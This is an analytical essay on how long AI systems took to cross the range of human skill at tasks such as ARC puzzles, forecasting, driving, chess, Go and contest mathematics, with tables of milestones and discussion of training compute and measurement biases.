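OpenAI's GDPval, the set of work tasks described earlier, resembles professional work more closely than an exam does. Each task requires a finished product, and the professionals involved had an average of 14 years' experience. In 2025, two years after GPT-4 passed the bar, graders rated the best model's work as at least equal to the human expert's in just under half of the comparisons. Performance had roughly tripled since the 2024 generation of models, and Epoch AI found that models matched the professionals soon afterwards.

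On this evidence, models passed professional examinations two to three years before they matched experienced people on well-specified work. That estimate is rough, because GDPval combines many occupations and its graders often disagreed. GDPval also gives the model a clear description of each task. On TheAgentCompany, a 2024 test in which agents had to browse the web, write code and deal with simulated colleagues, the best agents completed only about 30% of 175 tasks on their own. Much stronger agents have since replaced them, but their developers' models could already pass the bar exam at the time.

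## Where did AI stay below the best people for years?

The Todai Robot project stalled short of its goal, and AI has stalled at other tasks too. Some of these stalls ended abruptly when developers built better general-purpose models. At other tasks, AI kept improving but took years to approach the best people, and at a few it still seems behind. Leaving these cases out makes the average crossing time look too short.

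| Task | Start | Slow stretch | Latest evidence | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Language models at 5% or less until 2024 | Above 75% in December 2024 | Stall ended |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | About 3% in May 2025 | Above 90% in 2026 | Stall ended |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% at release | 62.7% in September 2026 | Stall ended |
| Crosswords | 2012 | Nine years below the best solvers | Won a leading tournament in 2021 | Slow climb |
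| Driving | 2004 | 16 years to a public driverless service | Fewer serious crashes than average drivers | Slow climb |
| Forecasting | 2024 | A year with no clear gain on professionals | Close to professionals in 2026 | Slow climb |
| Household tasks | 2010 | Still far below people | 12% success in 2026 | Gap remains |
| Contract bridge | 1990s | No win at the full game | Won at card play only, in 2022 | Gap remains |
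| NetHack | 2021 | No program finished the game that year | Too old to settle the matter | Uncertain |

### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids and what a hidden rule turns them into. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024, although a specialised program had reached about 20% in a 2020 contest. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public practice puzzles, but not on the test puzzles.

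ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. Margondai and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes, and that essentially every puzzle was solved by at least some people. The best models went from about 3% in May 2025 to above 90% in 2026. That is well above people's 62% success rate, but it doesn't show how models compare with the best solvers, who might also score above 90%.

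ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark.

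The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way. With this harness, a model keeps only its own written notes between moves. A second harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra scored up to 99.9% with the second harness, and 98.6% at the same "max" reasoning setting that gave 62.7% on the standard one.

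Some of the low scores earlier in the year were therefore partly due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar changes tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. A tripling can't explain the whole rise since March, because it would raise a score of 0.5% to only 1.5%.

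ARC Prize set a modest human baseline. It tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. Once a leading model understood a game, it generally needed about as few actions as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Astra has therefore passed the typical successful player, but nobody has compared it with the best players.

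### Crosswords and driving

Matthew Ginsberg's crossword program, Dr.Fill, first entered the American Crossword Puzzle Tournament in 2012 and placed 141st. It improved over the next nine years and narrowly outscored every human entrant in 2021, after Ginsberg began working with language researchers at Berkeley. Their neural network proposed answers to the clues, and a search algorithm chose answers whose letters fit together. Dr.Fill made three errors, but the tournament also rewards speed, so its win does not show that it was better at working out clues than the best human solvers.

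Driving took longer. In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a desert race of about 140 miles for driverless vehicles, and the best one covered about seven. Five vehicles finished a similar course a year later. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gave an outside observer's impression that progress had stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until 2020.

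Waymo has since published much better evidence. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The human figure covers all drivers, including drunk, tired and inexperienced ones, so a careful, sober driver would crash less often. The study shows that Waymo's cars were safer than the average driver on the roads they served. It doesn't show that they had matched the best drivers or could drive as safely everywhere.

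### Forecasting

Since 2024 the forecasting website Metaculus has compared bots with professional forecasters on questions about future events. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, if the bots gave probability b to the outcome that occurred and the professionals gave it p, the bots score

100 × ln(b / p)

For example, if the bots gave 70% and the professionals 80%, the bots score about −13. The table shows the average score per question for a team of the best bots, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

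| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals ahead by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The first four seasons show no improvement, and Metaculus notes that the bots' true level could have been about −15 throughout. Almost the entire gap then closed within a year. The 95% range for spring 2026 is −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a modest lead. Nine of the ten professionals still each outscored every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

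The bots' progress looks steadier in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. The best bot came 25th in June 2025 and eighth out of 549 in September, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), a blog quoting a press report. A bot came third in spring 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that a bot won for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that others came second and fifth.

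The win surprised Metaculus users, who in July had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal, and the entrants may not be the world's best forecasters. The comparison with professionals is better evidence, and it shows AI roughly equal to them.

Whether AI has matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events, is harder to assess. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on its benchmark. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had worked largely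 alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do better when they work in teams and update over time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable each year.

Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and the AI systems receive the market's current price. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that none, including the superforecasters' median forecast, beat the market price after correction for the number of tests. A system might therefore match superforecasters on these questions by doing little more than repeating the price.

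Earlier claims that AI had matched human forecasters had a different weakness, because they relied on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that a bot can come across those answers during its research. In one such test, on 177 questions, the model beat a human crowd only after the researchers statistically adjusted its forecasts but not the crowd's.

The bots' main advantage seems to be how much research they can do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with the forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one cup question, Preseen's bot read Amharic election results in PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. He thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that thorough research makes judgement less important than he once believed.

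People may still be better at other kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that experts thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how much an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. AI forecasts over several years are largely untested, because capable bots have not existed for long enough.

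Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, predict that AI will never forecast geopolitical events much better than trained people, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be. Rough equality in 2026 is consistent with this prediction, but also with AI continuing to improve past human level. A few more seasons against professionals should help show which is happening.

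### Where people still seem to be ahead

Household work is the clearest remaining gap. In 2010 a robot at Berkeley folded all 50 towels it was given, but took more than 20 minutes per towel. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford's *2026 AI Index* for a robot success rate of only 12% on household tasks. They assume a human rate of 100% because people do these tasks routinely. An exact human score would hardly change the conclusion, but the 12% average could mean either that robots fail at nearly everything or that they do a few tasks well.

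In contract bridge, two pairs of partners bid for the right to set the terms of play, then play out their cards. Partners can't see each other's hands, so they use bids to describe them. In 2022 NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, outscored eight world champions in 67 of 80 sets of deals. But the test covered only playing the cards for the side that had won the bidding. NooK did not have to bid, defend or cooperate with a human partner, so the result doesn't show who would win at the full game.

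The evidence is weaker still for NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 in which a run can last many thousands of moves and a single death ends it. At a 2021 research contest, programs with hand-written rules beat those that had learned to play, and no program finished the game. Models have since improved so much at unfamiliar games that this result cannot show that they still trail the best people in 2026.

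### What held AI back?

A shortage of examples cannot have been a lasting obstacle in the ARC tests, because models learned to solve them even though each puzzle or game is new to the solver by design. The models used a general problem-solving ability that developers had trained on other tasks with answers a computer could check. The same seems true of forecasting, where the leading bots use general-purpose language models.

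Scarce data may matter more for robots. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to Margondai and colleagues, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. If robots also need far more experience than people do, they are at a serious disadvantage, because the internet has plenty of text but few records of how hard a hand should grip a wet plate.

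Forecasting questions can take months to resolve, but this explains less of the forecasting gap than it seems to, because developers can give a bot old news and have it forecast the same past event repeatedly. They must prevent the answer from leaking in, and they still need new questions to confirm that the bot has improved. Robots can also practise in simulation, but the skill carries over to a real kitchen only if the simulation reproduces friction, soft materials and clutter well enough.

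Rare events are the most convincing explanation for the delay in driving. A car can handle nearly every mile well and still be unsafe, because crashes happen in the few miles it handles badly. Because serious crashes are rare, safety also takes a long time to prove. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of a fleet having none over 250 million miles is e^(−3), or about 5%. So even a fleet with no fatal accidents would need to drive about 250 million miles to provide good evidence that it was safer than human drivers, more than four times the distance in Waymo's study.

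AI may have lagged in bridge because few people worked on it. Hidden cards alone probably don't explain the gap, since Ataraxos mastered Stratego, which hides far more, at little cost. In forecasting, a small project was enough to win the 2026 cup once strong general models existed. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, which beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

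The stalls that ended therefore best support the explanation that the general models of the time lacked an ability that later ones acquired. We can't infer from them whether robots will catch up as abruptly, because none of them involved physical hardware. Driving did involve hardware, but cars were already reliable before anyone tried to automate them, while household robots still need better hands as well as better software.

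## How do the crossing times compare, and how far did AI go past the best people?

AI took 20 to 50 years to cross the human range at most of the classic games, and about five years at contest mathematics and programming. Some of that difference reflects faster progress, but some comes from how researchers choose tasks and when they start counting. After passing the best people, chess engines kept gaining rating points at about the same yearly rate, while programs for draughts and ImageNet reached the limit of what the task could measure.

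### Attempts to compare crossings

In an early comparison in 2015, Grace found that AI had taken about four decades to cross the human range in chess and about two in backgammon, and that progress in Go, poker, machine translation and driving also looked gradual. Grace knew of few clear cases in which AI had gone from below human level to above it in years instead of decades, and the most obvious ones were easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. But the best evidence came from games, which Grace acknowledged are similar enough that they could all be exceptions.

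AI Impacts later divided each history into three periods: from the first attempt to beginner level, from beginner to superhuman, and from superhuman to the present. Its standard for "superhuman" depended on the available evidence, ranging from a rating above the best person's in chess to a win over one strong professional in StarCraft. When sources disagreed about the start date for chess, it chose the later one, partly to avoid exaggerating how wide the human range is.

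Ellis planned to time five tasks in the same way but found that developers often tested their programs only against experts, which left no record of when the programs passed beginners. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* therefore relies on personal judgement for some of its dates. Ellis estimated that programs took more than 47 years to reach beginner level at summarising text and another 14 to reach average level. However, the first period covers programs that copied sentences from a text, and the second ends with a program that wrote its own. Ellis also called the image generator DALL-E superhuman at visual art in 2021 without any measured comparison with artists.

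Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, put many benchmarks on a single chart. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* gives the scale, on which each result has the position

(score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so every line begins at −1 and crosses human level at 0. On GPQA, where the best model started at 39% and experts scored 65%, a model with 52% would be at −0.5. The scale makes benchmarks easy to compare, but a benchmark on which models started five points behind people looks the same as one on which they started 80 points behind.

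The figure of one to two years comes from the most recent comparison, by Margondai and colleagues, and covers only tasks on which AI overtook the experts. They put most trust in results that outsiders had graded or audited, or that came from new problems, and noted that most of the other striking claims came from the developers.

### The dates side by side

The table combines AI Impacts' dates with later evidence on each task. "Below" is the time from the first working program to beginner level, and "above" runs to 2026. Protein structure prediction is missing because it has no human range to cross.

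| Domain | Milestones used | Years below | Years within | Years above | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rated 800 in 1957; passed Kasparov's rating in 2006 | About 0 | 49 | 20 | Medium |
| Draughts | Beat novices by 1956; drew with the champion in 1994 | About 5 | 38 | 13, then solved | Medium |
| Backgammon | Early programs; TD-Gammon in the early 1990s | Unknown | About 20 | 30 or more | Low |
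| Go | Beginner between 1968 and 1987; superhuman in 2017 | 0 to 19 | 30 to 49 | 9 | Medium |
| No-limit poker | Orac in 1984, already above beginner; Libratus in 2017 | Unknown | 33 or more | 9 | Medium |
| StarCraft | Beat new players in 1998; beat professionals in 2018 | About 0 | 21, to professional level only | Not shown | Low |
| ImageNet | Untrained people in 2012; one trained person in 2015, or the best of five in 2020 or later | 14 or more | 3, or 8 to 10 | 4 to 11 | Medium |
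| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below eye doctors in 1996; level with them in 2016 | Unknown | 20, near the top only | Not shown | Low |
| Contest mathematics | First human comparison in 2021; full marks at the IMO in 2026 | Unknown | About 5 | Not shown | Medium |
| Contest programming | Short programs in 2021; AtCoder finals in 2026 | Unknown | About 5 | Under 1 | Medium |

The choice of milestones matters a lot for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye from high blood sugar that doctors diagnose from photographs. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson set expert level at the average performance of 14 ophthalmologists, who on average detected 82% of diseased cases (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 95% of healthy ones (specificity).

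The earliest program Johnson found, from 1996, had a sensitivity of 88.4% and a specificity of 83.5%. It missed fewer cases than the doctors, but it would have wrongly flagged 165 of every 1,000 healthy patients, compared with the doctors' 50. In late 2016, a Google program had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4%, so it would have wrongly flagged 66. Johnson says this progress took about ten years, but the two programs are twenty years apart.

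Progress between those dates wasn't steady. A 2007 program had lower sensitivity and specificity than the 1996 one, and a 2013 program detected 97% of cases but cleared only 59% of healthy patients. These comparisons are rough because the teams used different photographs.

Johnson calls the Google result slightly superhuman, but that seems too strong because the algorithm's specificity was below the doctors' average. Later tests support a more modest claim. Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* reports that an algorithm was more accurate than unassisted general ophthalmologists, and that retina specialists were not significantly more accurate than the algorithm. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans. The algorithms' sensitivity ranged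 from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders.

### Have crossings become faster?

In the table, crossings that started later took less time. Benchmarks show a similar trend. According to *Dynatask* (2022), older ones such as ImageNet and Switchboard took several years to reach saturation, while three language tests, SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE, took about one. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that tests their makers expected to challenge models for years now reach saturation within months.

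This trend exaggerates the speed-up, partly because a crossing's length is known only once it ends. Suppose researchers begin work on ten tasks in 2021, and AI will take two years to cross the human range at five of them and twenty years at the other five. In 2026 the completed crossings average two years, although the true average for all ten is eleven. The table omits household robots and bridge programs because their crossings are incomplete. Sorting crossings by end date avoids this problem and makes the trend look weaker. For example, the crossings in Go and no-limit poker both ended in 2017 after more than 30 years.

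Benchmark records also start late. Researchers had worked on image classification since at least 1998, but the ImageNet contest began only in 2010, two years before a program beat the typical untrained person. People tend to build a benchmark once a task seems worth attempting with current methods, so its record leaves out the earlier years. They sometimes misjudge this. Kiela and colleagues point out that GLUE's makers thought solving it was beyond the methods of the time, but models saturated it within a year.

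Some benchmark makers now choose questions because current models fail them. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year, according to Stanford HAI. Models can score very low on such a test at first even if they are close to answering many of its questions, which makes the later rise look faster.

Picking only famous benchmarks could also have exaggerated the trend, but a much larger sample shows a similar pattern. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) covered 1,688 vision and language benchmarks and found that a large fraction quickly came close to saturation. This sample cannot correct for late starts, since it also consists of benchmarks.

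The early evidence also comes mostly from games. Four of the six tasks that AI Impacts timed are games, and three of those are board games. The recent evidence comes mostly from written questions with checkable answers, so comparing early and recent crossings partly means comparing different kinds of task.

A fairer test compares only the upper part of the range, from trained player to best in the world. Chess programs took 25 years to get from a master's rating in 1981 to Rybka's rating in 2006. Go programs took five years to get from strong amateur level in 2012 to superhuman play in 2017. In programming, AI took two years to get from the middle of the IOI rankings in 2024 to beating the best contestant in 2026. These starting levels are only roughly equivalent, and three tasks are a small sample, but a higher starting level cannot explain why the recent crossings were shorter.

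Another way to avoid most of these biases is to measure the same ability over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found that several of four measures of AI progress clearly accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. According to the paper, progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

On broader measures, the crossing takes longer than one or two years. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places models and groups of people on one scale, using their scores on technical and scientific benchmarks. Its trend line passes the average person in December 2022, educated non-specialists in February 2024 and specialists in May 2025. It would pass top performers in October 2027, almost five years after the average person.

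That last date is very uncertain because the top-performer level depends on only two scores. One is the IMO medallist's 90% on MATH problems, which o1 had already exceeded in 2024. A follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), separates kinds of skill and gets different dates for each. At the end of August 2026, leading models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. In long practical tasks on a computer, they were only just reaching the level of educated non-specialists, and on abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average person but not experts. The follow-up had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker, and four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently.

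AI has therefore probably become several times faster at crossing the upper part of the human range, at least on text or code tasks with checkable answers. The drop in crossing time from half a century to one year comes mostly from starting the measurement at a different point.

### Chess engines after 2006

By AI Impacts' figures, chess programs gained an average of 43 Elo points a year within the human range, from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006. They then gained 47 a year until July 2020, when the best engine on the Swedish rating list was rated 3558. If these ratings are right, the rate of progress barely changed when programs passed the best people.

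The earlier rate, though, depends on the unsourced figure of 800, while the later one depends on games between engines. If the Swedish list drifted up by 100 points relative to human ratings after 2006, the later rate would be 40 points a year instead of 47.

Draws have the opposite effect. An engine that wins ten games out of 100 and draws the other 90 scores 55%, which is a lead of only 35 Elo points. As engines make fewer losing mistakes, a real improvement adds fewer points.

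The draws don't show that engines are close to perfect. A participant in the forum discussion *Top programs get today 3-5 elo from core doubling* recalls that Stockfish drew a very high share of its games against itself before it adopted a neural network to evaluate positions. Later versions have a measurable advantage over it.

According to the discussion's title, doubling the number of processor cores adds 3 to 5 points to an engine's rating, far less than the 30 to 60 points per hardware doubling that Grace reported in 2015. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a program rarely uses twice as many cores with full efficiency. Even so, they suggest that faster hardware improves ratings much less than it used to, and that recent gains have depended more on better software.

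Further gains by the engine hardly matter to a human opponent. Its rating of 3558 is 676 points above the highest human rating. If the two scales matched, the human record holder would expect to score about two points in 100 games against it, or about one if the engine gained another 100 rating points. Go programs may have moved ahead much faster, since the estimate given earlier suggests that AlphaGo Zero was already more than 1,500 points above the best people in 2017.

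### Ceilings and open problems

Draughts has a definite ceiling, because a program that follows the 2007 solution from the starting position can't lose. But the game is only "weakly" solved, so such a program might be poor at setting traps for a weaker opponent, and programs could still improve at winning after 2007.

Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* reports that the best accuracy on ImageNet was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points in 2022. The wrong labels described earlier would have kept even a perfect system close to that score, so the flat results are weak evidence about whether machine vision was still improving.

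Scores on a benchmark can level off before models reach the highest achievable score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the top models score about the same and are close to that limit. If they score about the same but well below it, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, and better models or tests may restart progress. The two are often hard to tell apart because researchers seldom know the highest achievable score.

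Human skill in mathematics extends beyond the olympiads into research, which benchmarks cover only in part. FrontierMath contains research-level problems that can take experts hours. In 2025, about 40 exceptional undergraduates and specialists were tested in teams, with internet access and four and a half hours. Together, the teams solved 35% of the problems they were given. The time limit makes this a low estimate of what mathematicians can do.

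QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best AI score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, scored by GPT-6 Astra. The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 has no comparable score for individual mathematicians, so these results can't show how long AI took to cross the range of human skill.

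Even FrontierMath has a ceiling, because people already know the answers to its problems. Paul Erdős left open problems without that limit, and solving one would go beyond what any person had achieved, provided that nobody had already published a solution. Researchers need to check for this, since one Erdős problem had already appeared in a Chinese olympiad selection test. The number of problems solved is also a poor measure of ability, because some remained open due to their difficulty and others because few people had tried them.

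### People improved too

Top human skill can rise after a machine passes it. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used the Go program KataGo to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. The analysis allowed for differences between players, so the arrival of stronger professionals cannot easily explain the rise.

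Memorising the programs' moves doesn't fully explain it either. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Before 2016, a move that created a new sequence was on average 0.61 points worse on the study's quality index than other moves. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.09 points, so players had become much better at choosing new moves.

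The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so it cannot prove that AI caused the improvement. But the timing supports that explanation. The essayist Karlsson notes that the improvement coincided with the release of Leela Zero, a free Go program that let players build tools showing the reasoning behind its moves.

Ratings can't show whether chess players improved in the same way, because if everyone improves equally, nobody's rating changes. AI Impacts suggests the record rating of 2882 is probably higher than it would have been without engines, and cites Magnus Carlsen's admiration for the chess program AlphaZero. But Carlsen set that record in 2014, three years before AlphaZero existed, so only earlier engines could have helped him.

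## Why can one training run cover in hours what took decades?

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to past Kasparov's rating. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random moves and overtook Stockfish, an engine much stronger than Kasparov, after four hours of training. In those four hours, thousands of chips ran a method that researchers had already worked out. The 49 years include the time people needed to find good methods and build computers that could run them.

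Speed can be measured in three ways: the calendar years a research field takes, the hours one training run takes, and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations the run uses. A run that takes longer can use less compute. KataGo took 19 days to reach the top level in Go, much longer than AlphaZero, but it ran on about 27 chips, compared with AlphaZero's 5,000.

### AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero and KataGo

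*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with the rules but no human games. Each game had its own neural network. As in AlphaGo, the network guides a tree search. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the result of the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

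| Program and game | Chips | Time | Chip-years | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,000 TPUs | 4 hours | 2.3 | Passed Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 5,000 TPUs | Under 2 hours | Under 1.1 | Passed Elmo, the computer champion |
| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 TPUs | 8 hours | 4.6 | Passed AlphaGo Lee |
| ELF OpenGo (Facebook), Go | 2,000 GPUs | 13 to 14 days | 74 | Superhuman |
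| KataGo, Go | About 27 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 | Passed ELF OpenGo |

A chip-year is one chip running for a year. It allows only a rough comparison between programs because some used TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and others used GPUs, which are graphics processors. The AlphaZero rows leave out the 64 newer TPUs that trained the networks while 5,000 older ones played the games. With a single TPU playing the games, the four hours of chess training would have taken more than two years.

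DeepMind used games at one second per move to determine when AlphaZero overtook Stockfish during training. At one minute per move, the fully trained AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The two programs ran on different hardware, so the score doesn't reflect only the difference between their methods.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned only Go. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. That is a lead of only about 70 Elo points, so three days of training had brought AlphaGo Zero close to AlphaZero's strength. DeepMind trained the final version of AlphaGo Zero for about a month, roughly 100 times the eight hours AlphaZero needed to pass AlphaGo Lee.

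*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) showed that self-play training could take far less computation. Wu puts AlphaZero's main Go run at about 41 TPU-years and estimates that KataGo learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo. To find out why, he retrained KataGo for about two days at a time, leaving out one improvement in each run. Six groups of changes each sped up training by a factor of 1.25 to 1.65, and these factors multiply to about nine. Wu suspects that the combined gain was larger, because several changes were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended.

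The most valuable change was to give the network more detailed feedback. AlphaZero's network learned only who had won each game, while KataGo's also learned the final score and who owned each point on the board. If a player loses because they misjudged a corner, the extra information shows where the mistake was.

KataGo's later networks are stronger, but according to Wang and colleagues, they took more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, compared with 513 for the original run.

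### What a training curve leaves out

A graph of AlphaZero's rating against training time leaves out the years researchers spent developing its method, including the experiments that failed. TD-Gammon had learned backgammon through self-play in the early 1990s, Go programmers had adopted Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, and AlexNet had shown the power of deep networks in 2012. Even with AlphaZero's complete code, a chess researcher in 1957 would have had no computer able to run it.

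Repeating a known result can also be far quicker than getting it the first time. The first Go program appeared in 1968, and the field took until 2012 to reach strong amateur play. Several people have since used Wu's code to train a program from random play to strong or top amateur level on a single GPU within days.

We can't predict later progress by extending a training curve. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that each network trained to play the board game Hex improved quickly for a while and then levelled off. Getting past that level required a new, more expensive run with a larger network. When a whole field levels off, researchers may need a new method, and nobody knows in advance how long finding one will take.

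The skill a training run produces is also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing AI, notes that AlphaZero's method worked for three games but that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

### Strength and training compute in Hex

Hex players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Researchers can change the difficulty by changing the board size. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using a total of about 500 GPU-hours.

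Very small amounts of training compute produced no improvement over random play. Beyond that, each tenfold increase added about 500 Elo points, until the best networks played perfectly. That is about 150 points per doubling, so a network with twice the training compute of its opponent should win roughly two games in three. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9 × 9 board required about 118,000 (7^6) times as much as a 3 × 3 board. Even so, a network could learn perfect play on the largest board in under three hours using one graphics card.

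Jones looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a network had made some key discovery, and found none. He warned that this smoothness could be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules. But Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). In their own paper, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), they checked this by recalculating the ratings without any games between two AlphaZero networks. Strength still grew with network size in almost the same way.

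Training can also replace search during play. In Hex, a program with ten times as much training compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much search per move to play equally well. A strong program running on a laptop may therefore depend on a great deal of earlier computation, which we would miss if we compared only the hardware used during play.

These results help explain why AlphaZero needed only four hours. With a suitable method, strength grows with total compute, and a company with thousands of chips can do in an afternoon what would take one chip years.

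### How much of chess progress came from hardware?

One view is that faster hardware explains nearly all of the progress. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) attributes the steady rise in chess ratings to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because exponentially faster hardware steadily increases how many moves ahead programs can search.

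Grace's estimate of 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware allows a rough test of this view. If hardware doubled every 18 months, it doubled about 33 times between 1957 and 2006, which would account for 980 to 1,960 of the roughly 2,100 points gained. But Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that the computing power chess programs actually used grew by 38% a year, doubling about every 26 months.

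| Growth in computing power | Doublings in 49 years | At 30 points each | At 60 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months | 33 | 980 points (47%) | 1,960 points (93%) |
| 38% a year | 23 | 680 points (33%) | 1,370 points (65%) |

Hardware's share could therefore be anywhere from a third to nearly all, and the number of Elo points gained from each doubling of hardware is also uncertain. Grace's range of 30 to 60 points comes from tests of the chess engine Rybka in which the number of machines doubled, not their speed. Programmers' rule of thumb was 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors.

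Earlier doublings of computing power were probably worth more. The Belle experiments found gains of about 200 points per ply, and each extra ply took about six times as much work, which makes 77 points per doubling. That rate cannot have lasted for the whole period, because 33 doublings would then have added about 2,550 points, more than programs gained from all causes, including better software. Rybka 4.1, for example, was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1 on equivalent hardware.

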